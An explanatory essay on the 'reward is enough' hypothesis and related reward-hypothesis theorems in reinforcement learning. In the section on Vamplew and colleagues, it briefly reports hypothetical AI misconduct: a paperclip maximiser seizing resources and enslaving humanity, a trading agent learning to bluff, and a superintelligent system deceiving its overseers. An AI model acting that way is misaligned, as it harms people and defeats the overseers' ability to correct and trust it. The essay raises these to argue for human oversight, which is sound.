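# The "reward is enough" hypothesis and its argument from natural intelligence

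## What the hypothesis says

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at the artificial intelligence company DeepMind, proposed the "reward is enough" hypothesis in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*. They suggested that abilities as different as seeing, remembering, talking and dealing with other people do not need separate explanations, because an animal or machine would need all of them to do well on one measure of success in a complicated world. The hypothesis comes out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They also concluded that a powerful enough reinforcement learner could turn out to be an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the flexible, wide-ranging competence that people have.

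### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning divides every situation into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. For a robot that carries letters around an office building, the agent is only the decision-making program. The environment includes the corridors, the lift, the clerks who get in the way, and the robot's own wheels, camera and battery. Silver and colleagues apply the same division to animals, treating the body as part of the environment in which the brain acts.

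At each time step t, the agent receives an observation Oₜ, here a camera picture and a battery reading, and picks an action Aₜ, such as rolling forward, docking at the charger or handing over a letter. The history Hₜ is the sequence O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂, ..., Oₜ. A policy α is a rule that picks the action from the history, so Aₜ = α(Hₜ). The environment then produces the next observation from the history, the action and possibly chance. Because a policy uses the whole history, it can include learning. A robot that found the east corridor blocked on Monday and avoids it on Tuesday may be following the same policy on both days.

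At every step, the agent receives a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. The letter robot might receive 1 whenever it delivers a letter and 0 otherwise. The agent has to maximise the return, the reward accumulated over time, which is usually calculated in one of three ways. Over four steps, a robot following one policy might deliver the nearest letter at once and then run out of battery, for rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. Under another policy, it might charge first and then deliver two letters, for rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1.

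- A finite sum gives 1 to the hasty robot and 2 to the patient one.
- A discounted sum shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of one half, the hasty robot still has 1 and the patient one has ¼ + ⅛ = 0.375.
- An average per step suits tasks that never end. If the same four steps repeat all day, the hasty robot averages 0.25 and the patient one 0.5.

So the form of the return can reverse which behaviour counts as best, and it belongs to the statement of the problem just as much as the reward does. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, fold the three into one expression for the value of a policy after n steps:

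Vₙ = E[ r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + … + (γ₁γ₂…γₙ₋₁)rₙ ]

Here E is the expected value, rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much rewards after step i count. A constant γ below 1 gives the discounted sum. If γ is always 1, the expression is the total reward, and comparing these totals over longer and longer periods covers the average-reward case. Setting γ to 0 at the end of an episode keeps later rewards out of that episode's total.

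Silver and colleagues add two conditions to make the problem more realistic. The agent has limited resources, such as a fixed amount of memory or a fixed number of neurons. The environment also keeps changing while the agent thinks, so a letter-delivery robot that takes too long to plan its route misses the lift.

### One goal or many

The hypothesis is that an agent's intelligence, and each of the abilities that make it up, can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they are a means to it. For example, a robot rewarded only for delivering letters will probably need many abilities to deliver a lot of them in a busy building. It will have to recognise doors, remember who sits where, plan around the lift and understand a clerk who says "she's moved upstairs". According to the hypothesis, the robot would develop perception, memory, planning and language because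 deliveries depend on them, without a separate reward for each.

Silver and colleagues contrast their hypothesis with the usual approach, in which researchers design a separate objective for each ability. Game theorists, for example, treat social intelligence as the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Language researchers break their field into tasks such as parsing sentences and labelling parts of speech, and vision researchers work on outlining and naming the objects in a picture. Silver and colleagues grant that training on labelled examples brought considerable success in perception, and that the single objective of predicting text did the same in language. But they argue that a separate objective leaves out why an animal has the ability at all. For example, a test of telling crocodiles from logs measures a skill but leaves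 out the danger of being eaten, which is why the animal needs it. They also argue that abilities developed under separate objectives have to be combined afterwards, whereas abilities that develop in service of one goal are already integrated.

The hypothesis is that some quite ordinary reward produces nearly every ability, even abilities the reward has nothing to do with, and that a great many other rewards would have done as well. Silver and colleagues call this "much stronger" than the claim that for every ability there is some reward that produces it, which is not what they are arguing. That weaker claim is easy to satisfy, because one can simply reward a machine each time it names an object correctly or produces a grammatical sentence. Economists have long known that a suitable number can encode more or less any behaviour. Sutton had already leaned towards the stronger claim in an online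 debate the previous December, quoted in TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021), where he described the goal in reinforcement learning as maximising "an arbitrary reward signal".

*Building artificial intelligence*, a reply published by TechTalks in July 2021, argues that the hypothesis is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and maximising reward is how one measures the achievement of goals, then explaining intelligence by reward is explaining it by itself. Sutton came close to granting the point in October 2021, in *What is AI?*, a recorded conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson published by AIhub. He adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and adds that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost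 by definition".

The charge seems fair for general intelligence, since the paper defines that as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly. It is much weaker for language or perception, which an observer can recognise without mentioning reward. A robot might break every delivery record without understanding anything people say to it, and whether it could do so in a given building is a question of fact.

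The phrase "rich environment" poses the greater risk of making the hypothesis empty. If a rich environment is by definition one where high reward requires many abilities, then an agent that earns high reward there has those abilities, and no observation could show otherwise. If someone painted guide lines on the office floor and numbered the desks, the letter robot could earn a perfect return with no language and hardly any vision, but this would not count against the hypothesis because the environment would not be rich. Evidence can still bear on whether the natural world, or any world that engineers can build, is rich for ordinary rewards. Silver and colleagues assume that nature is and that the environments of future machines will be. A McGill University lecturer, in course slides also titled *Reward is Enough*, agreed about nature but wrote that most environments in reinforcement learning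 research are definitely not rich enough. The same slides present the paper as "a thought experiment" and offer an alternative title, "Interaction + Goals are enough", which usefully makes the environment part of the claim.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The reward hypothesis is older and comes from Sutton. He told Hanson, in AIhub's transcript, that "all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a single scalar signal" (a scalar is a single number). This is a claim about what reward can express. The reward-is-enough hypothesis claims that the abilities appear when an agent pursues any one such goal. The learning conjecture, which the 2021 paper adds in a later section, is about machines that someone might build. It holds that powerful reinforcement learning agents, placed in complex environments, "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence".

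Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing their hypothesis with the older reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues, who work out the axioms that the reward hypothesis needs, also distinguish the two. Other writers have conflated them. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, for instance, uses "reward hypothesis" for the theory that an agent can learn any task within its reach if it has a suitable reward function, but the reward hypothesis concerns only whether goals can be expressed as reward, not whether an agent can learn to achieve them.

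Each of these claims can be true while another is false. The reward hypothesis may be false because some goals can't be expressed as a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives lexicographic orderings as an example. Under such an ordering, a robot must put avoiding collisions with people first, and letters matter only in choosing between equally safe policies, so no number of letters can justify a collision. Even if no scalar reward captures that goal, a reward of 1 per letter may still require perception, memory and language, which is all the reward-is-enough hypothesis needs. Precup and Singh evidently treated the questions as separate, since within months of *Reward is enough* both of them (Singh under the name Satinder Baveja) co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), a systematic study of the reward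 hypothesis.

The reward hypothesis could be true while the reward-is-enough hypothesis is false. This would be the case if every goal could be written as a reward, but each reward produced only a narrow skill. For example, reward for parsing would produce only a parser, and reward for deliveries would produce only a machine that follows painted lines.

The learning conjecture could be false even if the main hypothesis is true. Perhaps the best letter-carrying policy does involve every ability on the list, but no learner would find it in less than a million years of deliveries. Silver and his co-authors describe their main hypothesis as "agnostic to the nature of the agent", so an agent that got its abilities from evolution or hand-built design would support it just as well as one that learned them. The conjecture could also be true while the hypothesis, read as an account of all intelligence,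 is false. Engineers might get general intelligence from a single reward even though animals work differently. Vamplew and colleagues believe roughly that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness but produces animals that balance hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company, with no single objective over them.

The reward hypothesis and the 2021 hypothesis are not fully separate, though. "Taken to its limit", in the paper's words, the newer claim covers all intelligence, so a mind whose intelligence served a goal that no scalar reward can express would be a counterexample to both. It would not refute the more modest reading, on which many abilities arise from many rewards. That reading can also be accepted in part. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. They also accept that it can give rise to language, but doubt that it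 accounts for language as people use it, where a speaker may want to persuade someone and still keep their trust.

### What the paper does not claim

Hanson complained to Sutton that the paper says little about how an agent builds a model of its world. Sutton answered that the paper could not cover this because it is about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." According to AIhub, he added that reward specifies the problem well enough to drive the creation of a model, since an agent needs a model to get reward. He compared this with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation, which are what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical system that runs the algorithm. Sutton places reinforcement learning on the first level.

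This describes the hypothesis well but doesn't fit the learning conjecture, which is about solutions. Earlier in the conversation, Hanson summarised the paper as claiming that an agent trying to maximise reward in some general setting will become generally intelligent, and Sutton called that summary "not unfair".

The paper's reservations mostly concern the conjecture. Silver and colleagues report no new experiments. They cite earlier programs that learned to play board games and Atari video games or to grip objects with a robot arm, but concede that these tasks are far narrower than those an animal faces. They give no theoretical guarantee about sample efficiency, the amount of experience an agent needs before it performs well, and admit that environments can be constructed in which learning will fail. They don't name an algorithm that would succeed, and say it may be "as-yet-undiscovered".

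In moving from problem to solution, "Reward is enough" argues that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its return, any ability its environment repeatedly demands must ultimately appear. But a learner can improve every day by smaller and smaller amounts and level off well short of the behaviour that would have needed language. A robot that has mastered the ground floor may never learn to use the lift. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and treats it as the central question of reinforcement learning, to be tackled directly.

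"Reward is enough" accepts that a reward-maximising agent will sometimes need knowledge from the start, although TechTalks attributes to it the view that learning starts from nothing. A new-born gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. The paper also allows an agent to learn from signals other than reward, such as by predicting its next observations, as long as this helps it get more reward later. Both concessions make the position more believable but also harder to test, because a system could owe most of its competence to what its designers built in, or to prediction, and still count as a success for reward.

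## Sutton's reward hypothesis and the theorems that test it

Sutton stated the reward hypothesis on a web page in 2004, seventeen years before *Reward is enough*. Taha gives the same date in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as the maximisation of "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". The computer scientist Michael Littman presented this sentence in an online lecture in 2017, and Bowling and colleagues, in the slides for a talk, credit it jointly to Littman and Sutton. It also appears in the 2018 edition of Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field, along with modelling environments rather than agents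 and treating learning as the search for a solution rather than as continual adaptation.

Sutton also accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence. Bowling and colleagues point out that this definition and the reward hypothesis together imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

But Sutton's wording doesn't specify what counts as a goal or what a reward may depend on. The theorems below make different assumptions about both, which explains most of the apparent disagreement between them.

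### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The 2021 study of Markov reward by Abel, Precup and colleagues contains the best-known negative result. Its environments have a finite number of states (situations the agent can be in), and the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the present state and action. The letter robot's reward of 1 per delivery is Markov, but a bonus for the third delivery of the day is Markov only if the state includes a count of deliveries.

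Abel, Precup and colleagues consider three kinds of task that someone might want a reward to express:

- A set of acceptable policies divides all policies into good and bad ones. For example, every policy that delivers the morning post within an hour on average might be acceptable.
- An ordering of policies ranks them, perhaps with policies that take half an hour above those that take an hour, and both above the rest.
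- An ordering of trajectories ranks particular sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, so it concerns what actually happened on a round and not the rule that produced it.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has a higher expected return from the starting state than every policy outside it.

Suppose the robot shuttles between two corridors and can keep to the left or the right in each. The clerks don't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both corridors so that they know where to walk. Of the four policies, only always-left and always-right are therefore acceptable.

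Suppose some Markov reward made always-left and always-right both optimal. Then left and right would each be a best action in both corridors. Any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so the mixed policies would also be optimal, and the reward would not separate them from the acceptable ones.

Letting one acceptable policy score higher than the other doesn't help. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. On each round trip, always-left earns L₁ + L₂ and always-right earns R₁ + R₂, while the mixed policies earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs have the same combined total, L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the mixed ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the second corridor's rewards equally for all four policies. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of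 lecture slides from McGill University, gives "Always go in the same direction" as a task of this type.

The theorem is that such tasks exist in some environments. An environment with only one state has none, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works. The informal restatement in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), that such tasks exist in any finite environment, is therefore too strong. Abel, Precup and colleagues also provide an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

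Their other type of counterexample concerns situations that never arise. For example, a robot always stays on the ground floor, but its supervisor accepts it only if it would keep to the left upstairs. A robot that stays downstairs but would keep to the right upstairs has the same experiences, and so gets the same return under any reward. Bowling and colleagues rule this out as a goal, since on their account policies that lead to the same experiences are equally good. That seems right if the robot will never go upstairs. If it might, the upper floor belongs in the environment, and a reward can then depend on which side the robot keeps to there.

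In 2022, Abel and several co-authors described an easy remedy for the corridor example, which is to enlarge the state. If the robot's state includes the side it used last, a reward of 1 for using that side again gives 1 per corridor to a robot that always goes left or always goes right, and nothing to one that keeps switching. The reward again depends only on the present state, but this works because that state now includes a memory. Haskell's *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works out how little memory is needed when preferences depend on the past. The method merges any two histories that end in the same physical state and leave the decision-maker with the same preferences about everything that might follow. Under Haskell's assumptions, this gives the smallest memory with which one can still evaluate plans step by step.

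The reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't need the remedy, because Silver and colleagues treat reward as a special kind of observation and allow observations to depend on the whole history. The limits proved in the 2021 theorem therefore apply to the type of reward that most algorithms use, but not to the history-dependent type that the hypothesis allows.

### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues instead define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, the sequences of observations and actions an agent goes through, and between gambles over histories, such as an even chance of a good day and a bad one. They avoid defining a goal as a policy because the agent would then only have to carry out the policy it was given, which would take little intelligence. On their account, an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, it always prefers the gamble over histories that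 the first policy produces.

This lets them use a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number, called utility, exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. In these axioms, A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", A ~ B means "A and B are equally good", and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

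- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. People break this axiom when they can't rank two things but don't find them equal either. Someone may be unable to choose between a career in music and one in law, and still be unable to choose after the law firm adds £500 to the salary. If the careers had been exactly equal, the £500 would have settled it.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A shopper might happily pay a little more for a better bicycle, and a little more again for a better one still, but then find the third bicycle far too expensive next to the first. The shopper's preferences go round in a circle.
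- Independence: for any p between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. So mixing the same third option into both sides must not change the preference. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it and yet prefer to toss a coin, because that is fairer. By independence, the toss should be no better than simply giving the sweet to the older child.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the gamble pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B. Someone who keeps a religious ban on pork might prefer a feast to plain bread, and bread to pork, but refuse to swap the bread for any gamble with the slightest chance of pork. For that person there is no break-even point.

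These four axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis trivially true. Let u(h) be the utility of a history h. Each time the agent adds a new experience t, it receives the resulting change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h), as its reward. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises their sum maximises its utility. But whoever assigns the rewards has to remember everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may not be able to compute them.

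They therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to obtain a reward that depends only on the latest experience. Write t·A for the future A preceded by the experience t. For each t there must be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ~ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

In terms of utility, this is the same as

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ [u(A) − u(B)]

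So putting the same experience before two futures can shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that depends on the experience, and it can't reverse which is better. Anyone who gets bored breaks the axiom. For example, a person who usually prefers curry to pasta for dinner may prefer pasta if they had curry for lunch. The clerks in the corridor example also break it, because they want the robot to be on the same side in the second corridor as it was in the first.

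The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), each depending only on the latest experience, for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and a gamble is better exactly when its expected u is higher. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the discounted sum that the previous section set out. It is easy to see why the fifth axiom is necessary: if one writes the equation for two different futures and subtracts, r(t) cancels and the axiom is what remains. To see why it is sufficient, let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0. The axiom then gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A), so the reward for t is just the utility of t on its own.

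The preferences also determine the discount, so whether an agent should use a discounted sum, a total or an average of rewards depends on its goal. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount from any preferences that satisfy the axioms.

Bowling and colleagues say they neither affirm nor refute the reward hypothesis. Their theorem turns it into the question of whether any real goal breaks an axiom. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed long ago that people's choices break such axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are different from their behavior while pursuing them. This reply works for the bicycle shopper, who would probably admit to being muddled. It is much weaker for the parent, who could study the independence axiom carefully and still want to toss the coin.

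We can keep the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. "The older child gets the sweet after a fair toss" is then a different history from "the older child gets the sweet because a parent chose", and preferring one to the other doesn't violate the axiom. This is the same move as adding memory to the state. But if we can describe histories in as much detail as we like, almost any preference can satisfy the axioms, and we no longer learn much about goals from the hypothesis.

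Limits on averages make a harder case. Suppose that the letter robot must deliver as many letters as possible while keeping its average quietness score at zero or above. A noisy round delivers one letter and scores −1, and a quiet round delivers none and scores +1. Compare two plans:

- Plan A is an even gamble between a noisy and a quiet round. It delivers 0.5 letters on average with a score of 0, so the rule permits it.
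- Plan B is always noisy. It delivers 1 letter with a score of −1, so the rule forbids it.

Plan A is therefore better. If both plans are instead mixed with an even chance of a quiet round, plan A falls to 0.25 letters and a score of 0.5, while plan B falls to 0.5 letters and a score of 0, which the rule now permits. Plan B is now better, which violates independence. The payoffs come from an abstract example by Bowling and colleagues, who credit the general point about constrained problems to the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári. Regulators routinely set limits on average pollution and accident rates, so such goals are hard to dismiss as irrational.

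Risk aversion can also be a problem for the reward hypothesis. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. It wants a high total but dislikes variation. If it always picks 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always picks the opposite of the first number, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean should pick the opposite, but to do so it must remember the first number, and a Markov reward that ignores the past can't express this preference. Bowling and colleagues, who give this example, think that memory solves it.

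### Strict priorities and vectors

Some goals break only the continuity axiom. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a person whose preferences satisfy the other three axioms still maximises an expected utility, but this utility may be a list of numbers instead of a single one. These lists are compared lexicographically, in the same way that the letter robot ranks safety above deliveries.

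Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a simple case in which a single number can't represent an agent's preferences. In this case, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. For example, an agent that accepts no added risk of death for any amount of food will choose a safe crust of bread over a feast with a one-in-a-billion risk of death.

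No single utility number can make an agent behave like this. Suppose the crust is worth 1, the feast 101 and death −1,000,000. The agent will then gamble on the feast whenever the risk of death is below about one in ten thousand. A larger penalty for death lowers this threshold, but never to zero. A utility made of two numbers solves the problem. Death has utility (−1, 0) and every safe outcome has utility (0, x), where x measures the food. The first number of a gamble's expected utility is then minus its probability of death, and the agent considers food only when two gambles are equally deadly. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a map on which leaving certain places carries a 0.1 chance of harm. From one place, the best policy gives up a large reward to take a safer route, but from another, where both routes are equally dangerous, it pursues the reward.

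Shakerinava and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for agents that act over time. The reward becomes a list of numbers ranked by priority, and a matrix replaces the discount. The matrix lets higher-priority numbers affect lower-priority ones but not the reverse. They also show that, with suitable discounting, these problems share a property with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is that some fixed policy with no randomness is best from every starting state. Problems with limits on averages lack this property, and their best policy may have to choose actions at random. The paper traces this difference to the axioms, since limits on averages violate both independence and continuity.

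Shakerinava and colleagues admit that objectives ruling out any trade-off may be rare in practice, and the food example shows why. An animal that leaves its burrow to eat accepts some risk from predators, and even a person who claims to put safety above everything crosses the road to buy a sandwich. The example works best for food beyond what the agent needs to stay alive, because food it does need also reduces its risk of death.

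In a known and fixed environment, a single number may be enough. Suppose that any two routes open to the agent either carry the same risk of death or differ by at least one in a thousand, and that their expected food never differs by more than 100. If the penalty for death is above 100,000, an agent that simply adds up rewards will always choose the safer route, as the strict agent does. The impossibility appears only when one reward has to work in every environment, including those with arbitrarily small risks. In the corridor example, by contrast, a Markov reward fails in one small, fully known environment.

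Abel and Ho use linguistics to interpret these results. They treat a reward as notation and the preference it produces as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. For example, suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours also rewards herself each time she runs faster than the day before. If she doesn't penalise herself for slowing down, she earns the most reward by speeding up and slowing down over and over. With a matching penalty, the extra reward encourages her daily without changing her original goal.

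Abel and Ho list several such notations for goals. They class first-order logic as equally expressive as Markov reward, and lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive goals as more expressive. They say the field still prefers Markov rewards because a computer can work out long-run values from them efficiently, one step at a time. On this view, it is unsurprising that one notation can't express every goal, and Markov reward may still be a sensible choice.

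### Several rewards or one

Vamplew and colleagues make the most sustained case for vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each objective. They first establish that Silver and colleagues mean a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues address the problem of multiple goals in their 2021 paper, noting that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Sutton had gone further in 2015, when he said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" after a talk by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who recall the remark in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

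Their computational argument begins with the fact that maximizing a weighted sum can rule out a balanced compromise. A self-driving car might have three routes to choose from. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the second 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and the third 4 for each. If speed has weight w and comfort 1 − w, the routes are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two is worth at least 5, so the car will never choose the balanced route, although many passengers would.

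A single number can still favor the balanced route if it isn't a weighted sum. If the car's reward at the end of each trip is the lower of its two scores, the balanced route earns 4 and the others earn nothing. In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues accept that such rewards exist but list their drawbacks. The reward arrives only at the end, which makes learning slow, and on an unpredictable route the car must keep track of both scores so far to decide well. They acknowledge that slow learning doesn't directly contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis. It is relevant to the learning conjecture, though, which is about what will happen in practice.

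A passenger might instead care about average scores over many trips rather than the scores on each trip. Choosing between the fast and the comfortable route by coin toss gives an average of 5 for speed and 5 for comfort, which is better than 4 and 4. But if the reward for each trip is the lower of its two scores, both routes get zero reward, and so does the coin toss. No other reward per trip would make the toss strictly best, because its expected reward is the average of the two routes' rewards. The example of the parent with the sweet has the same problem, which is a real limit on scalar reward.

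Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with one blended reward can't adapt when priorities change. If fuel becomes expensive, a car trained on a fixed mixture of speed, comfort and fuel use has to learn again, while a car with separate rewards can learn policies for many mixtures in advance and switch immediately. This seems a good reason for engineers to use vector rewards, but whether it counts against the hypothesis depends on what the single reward is. If the car's reward were its owner's money, a rise in the price of fuel would be a change in the environment, which a capable agent should learn to handle.

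The two sides also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues regard problems with several objectives as special cases, and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will cover them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar problem is the special case, because a scalar is a vector of length one. They are right that vector reward is the more general form. But an agent with vector reward still has to act, and Vamplew and colleagues explain in their forum post that it does so by using a utility function to turn its vector into a single number. For many goals, then, the dispute is about whether the rewards are combined inside the agent or before they reach it.

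Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology that animals have no single objective to maximise, whatever evolution selects for. They find several objectives at every level they examine, from brain chemistry to human values. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that no single signal could combine the two. They grant that parts of the brain may represent something like a common currency, but the relative values of different rewards change with the animal's condition, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

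This argument against scalar reward is weaker than it looks. A reward can depend on the animal's state, as in a formula that multiplies food by hunger. Since the body counts as part of the environment, Silver and colleagues can accept a variable exchange rate. A return also adds up rewards that arrive at different times. Vamplew and colleagues themselves allow that an agent with one outer reward might develop several inner ones, as evolved animals have. They consider it more practical to build such agents deliberately, but note that this practical point is not an argument against a theoretical hypothesis.

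Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument, by contrast, largely assumes that the hypothesis is right. The 2021 paper describes a machine that earns a reward for each pebble it collects and becomes more and more resourceful. This reminded them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from the AI safety literature in which a superintelligent machine that has to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. More ordinary agents could misbehave too. For example, software that trades a household's solar power might learn to bluff in the market because bluffing is profitable. They think it is very difficult to write a single reward that excludes all such behaviour, especially since people disagree about ethics and change their minds.

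Vamplew and colleagues propose training agents on several rewards, including rewards for safety and ethics, with people overseeing them in a repeating cycle. The agent learns a range of policies for different trade-offs, an overseer picks one, the agent carries it out, and the overseer reviews the result and adjusts the choice. Separate rewards also make it easier for an agent to explain itself, for example by reporting that it took a route that was a few seconds longer because this halved the chance of hitting someone. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, so none of this guarantees safety. It is also unclear how much using several rewards contributes, since somebody still has to specify each reward and how to trade them off. A reader of the forum post similarly asked what splitting a reward into several channels would add.

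Whatever the answer, it doesn't count against the claim that reward is enough for intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that even if scalar reward is enough for general intelligence, it is not enough for general intelligence that serves human interests. The pebble collector is a worry only if a single simple reward can produce great ability.

### What an inexpressible goal refutes

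The reward hypothesis covers every goal, so a single counterexample refutes it. Limits on averages and absolute priorities are good candidates. Defending the hypothesis against them requires either denying that they are proper goals or describing histories so finely that the hypothesis loses most of its content. The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only that a reward can express some ordinary goals, such as delivering letters.

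A goal that no reward can express could still be a problem for the "reward is enough" hypothesis if achieving it took an ability that no expressible goal requires. Such a goal is hard to find in a finite environment, because any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under a reward of 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. An agent that refuses every added risk of death therefore behaves exactly as some reward-maximiser would, and it needs the same eyesight, memory and planning. The exceptions are policies that must choose at random, which a scalar reward can leave tied with others but can't make uniquely best. It is difficult to think of an ability that only random choice would require.

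However, a reward built to match a policy supports only the weaker claim that Silver and colleagues distinguish from their own. The theorems can't support the stronger claim either, because some scalar rewards can be maximised without intelligence. For example, if the reward is always 0, doing nothing maximises it.

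## The paper's own examples, a squirrel and a pebble collector

Silver and colleagues rely mainly on examples to argue that an ordinary reward would produce intelligence. In one, a squirrel acts to keep its hunger low. In another, a kitchen robot receives a reward for cleanliness, which a person checks from time to time. In a third, a machine receives a reward of 1 whenever it collects a round pebble.

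In each example, earning a simple reward takes many abilities. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them on a swaying branch, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about them to prevent theft. The robot has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where they go, follow the family's conversation to predict the next mess, and encourage small children to be tidier.

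### The demand argument

Silver and colleagues write that rich environments "demand" abilities. They don't set out the argument formally, but it seems to have five steps:

1. In the squirrel's environment, an agent can earn high reward only if it has a certain ability, such as remembering where it buried its nuts.
2. The squirrel earns high reward.
3. So the squirrel has that ability.
4. The same reasoning covers the squirrel's other abilities, with the same reward each time.
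5. It would also work for most other rewards, because the natural world makes nearly any reward hard to earn in full.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Whether both are true depends largely on what "high" means. Suppose a squirrel with a good memory eats 910 nuts in a winter and a forgetful one, which finds nuts by smell, eats 900. If only 910 counts as high, step 1 is true, but step 2 is false of any squirrel that falls even slightly short of perfection. If 850 counts as high, step 2 is easy to satisfy, but step 1 is false because the forgetful squirrel also eats that many. The argument works much better if the forgetful squirrel eats only 300 nuts, since any standard between 300 and 910 then separates the two.

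The demand argument is therefore strong for abilities that an agent does badly without, and weak for abilities that slightly improve an agent already doing well. Silver and colleagues say that the squirrel "must presumably have" everything on their list, but they don't estimate how much food it would lose without each item. Losing its eyesight would probably be disastrous, while losing its ability to bluff might mean finding only a few fewer nuts.

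### Perception, company, new trees and mothers

Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one ability after another. Perception is the most convincing case, because an animal that can't tell food from poison will do badly whatever else it can do. They add that reward explains features of perception that tests with labelled pictures leave out. An animal chooses what to look at, and may hit a nut with a rock to find out whether it will break. Turning its head to check for predators takes time and energy. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for a swimmer than for someone walking past.

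Maximizing reward can require social intelligence because other agents are part of the environment, and an agent that can predict and influence them will usually earn more reward. Silver and colleagues think this can earn more than playing a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against any opponent. But if the opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, a player who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Against opponents who adapt, the player may have to become unpredictable again.

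Generalisation means applying what one has learned to new situations. Researchers often test it by moving a system between separate tasks, for example from photographs to paintings. Silver and colleagues argue that one long life in a complicated world already requires it. A fruit-eating animal may come to a new tree every day, and may also have to cope with an injury or a drought. An animal that eats a single kind of leaf from a single kind of tree needs to generalise less.

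They are more tentative about imitation, where they only "speculate" that reward could drive the full range of abilities. A baby watching its mother has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, without recorded demonstrations to copy, and it does better to copy her choice of food than her exact muscle movements. A person might even get the idea of a bridge from a log that has fallen across a stream. Step 1 is weaker here, because an agent that learns quickly by itself can do without imitation unless life is too short, or mistakes too harmful, for it to find things out alone.

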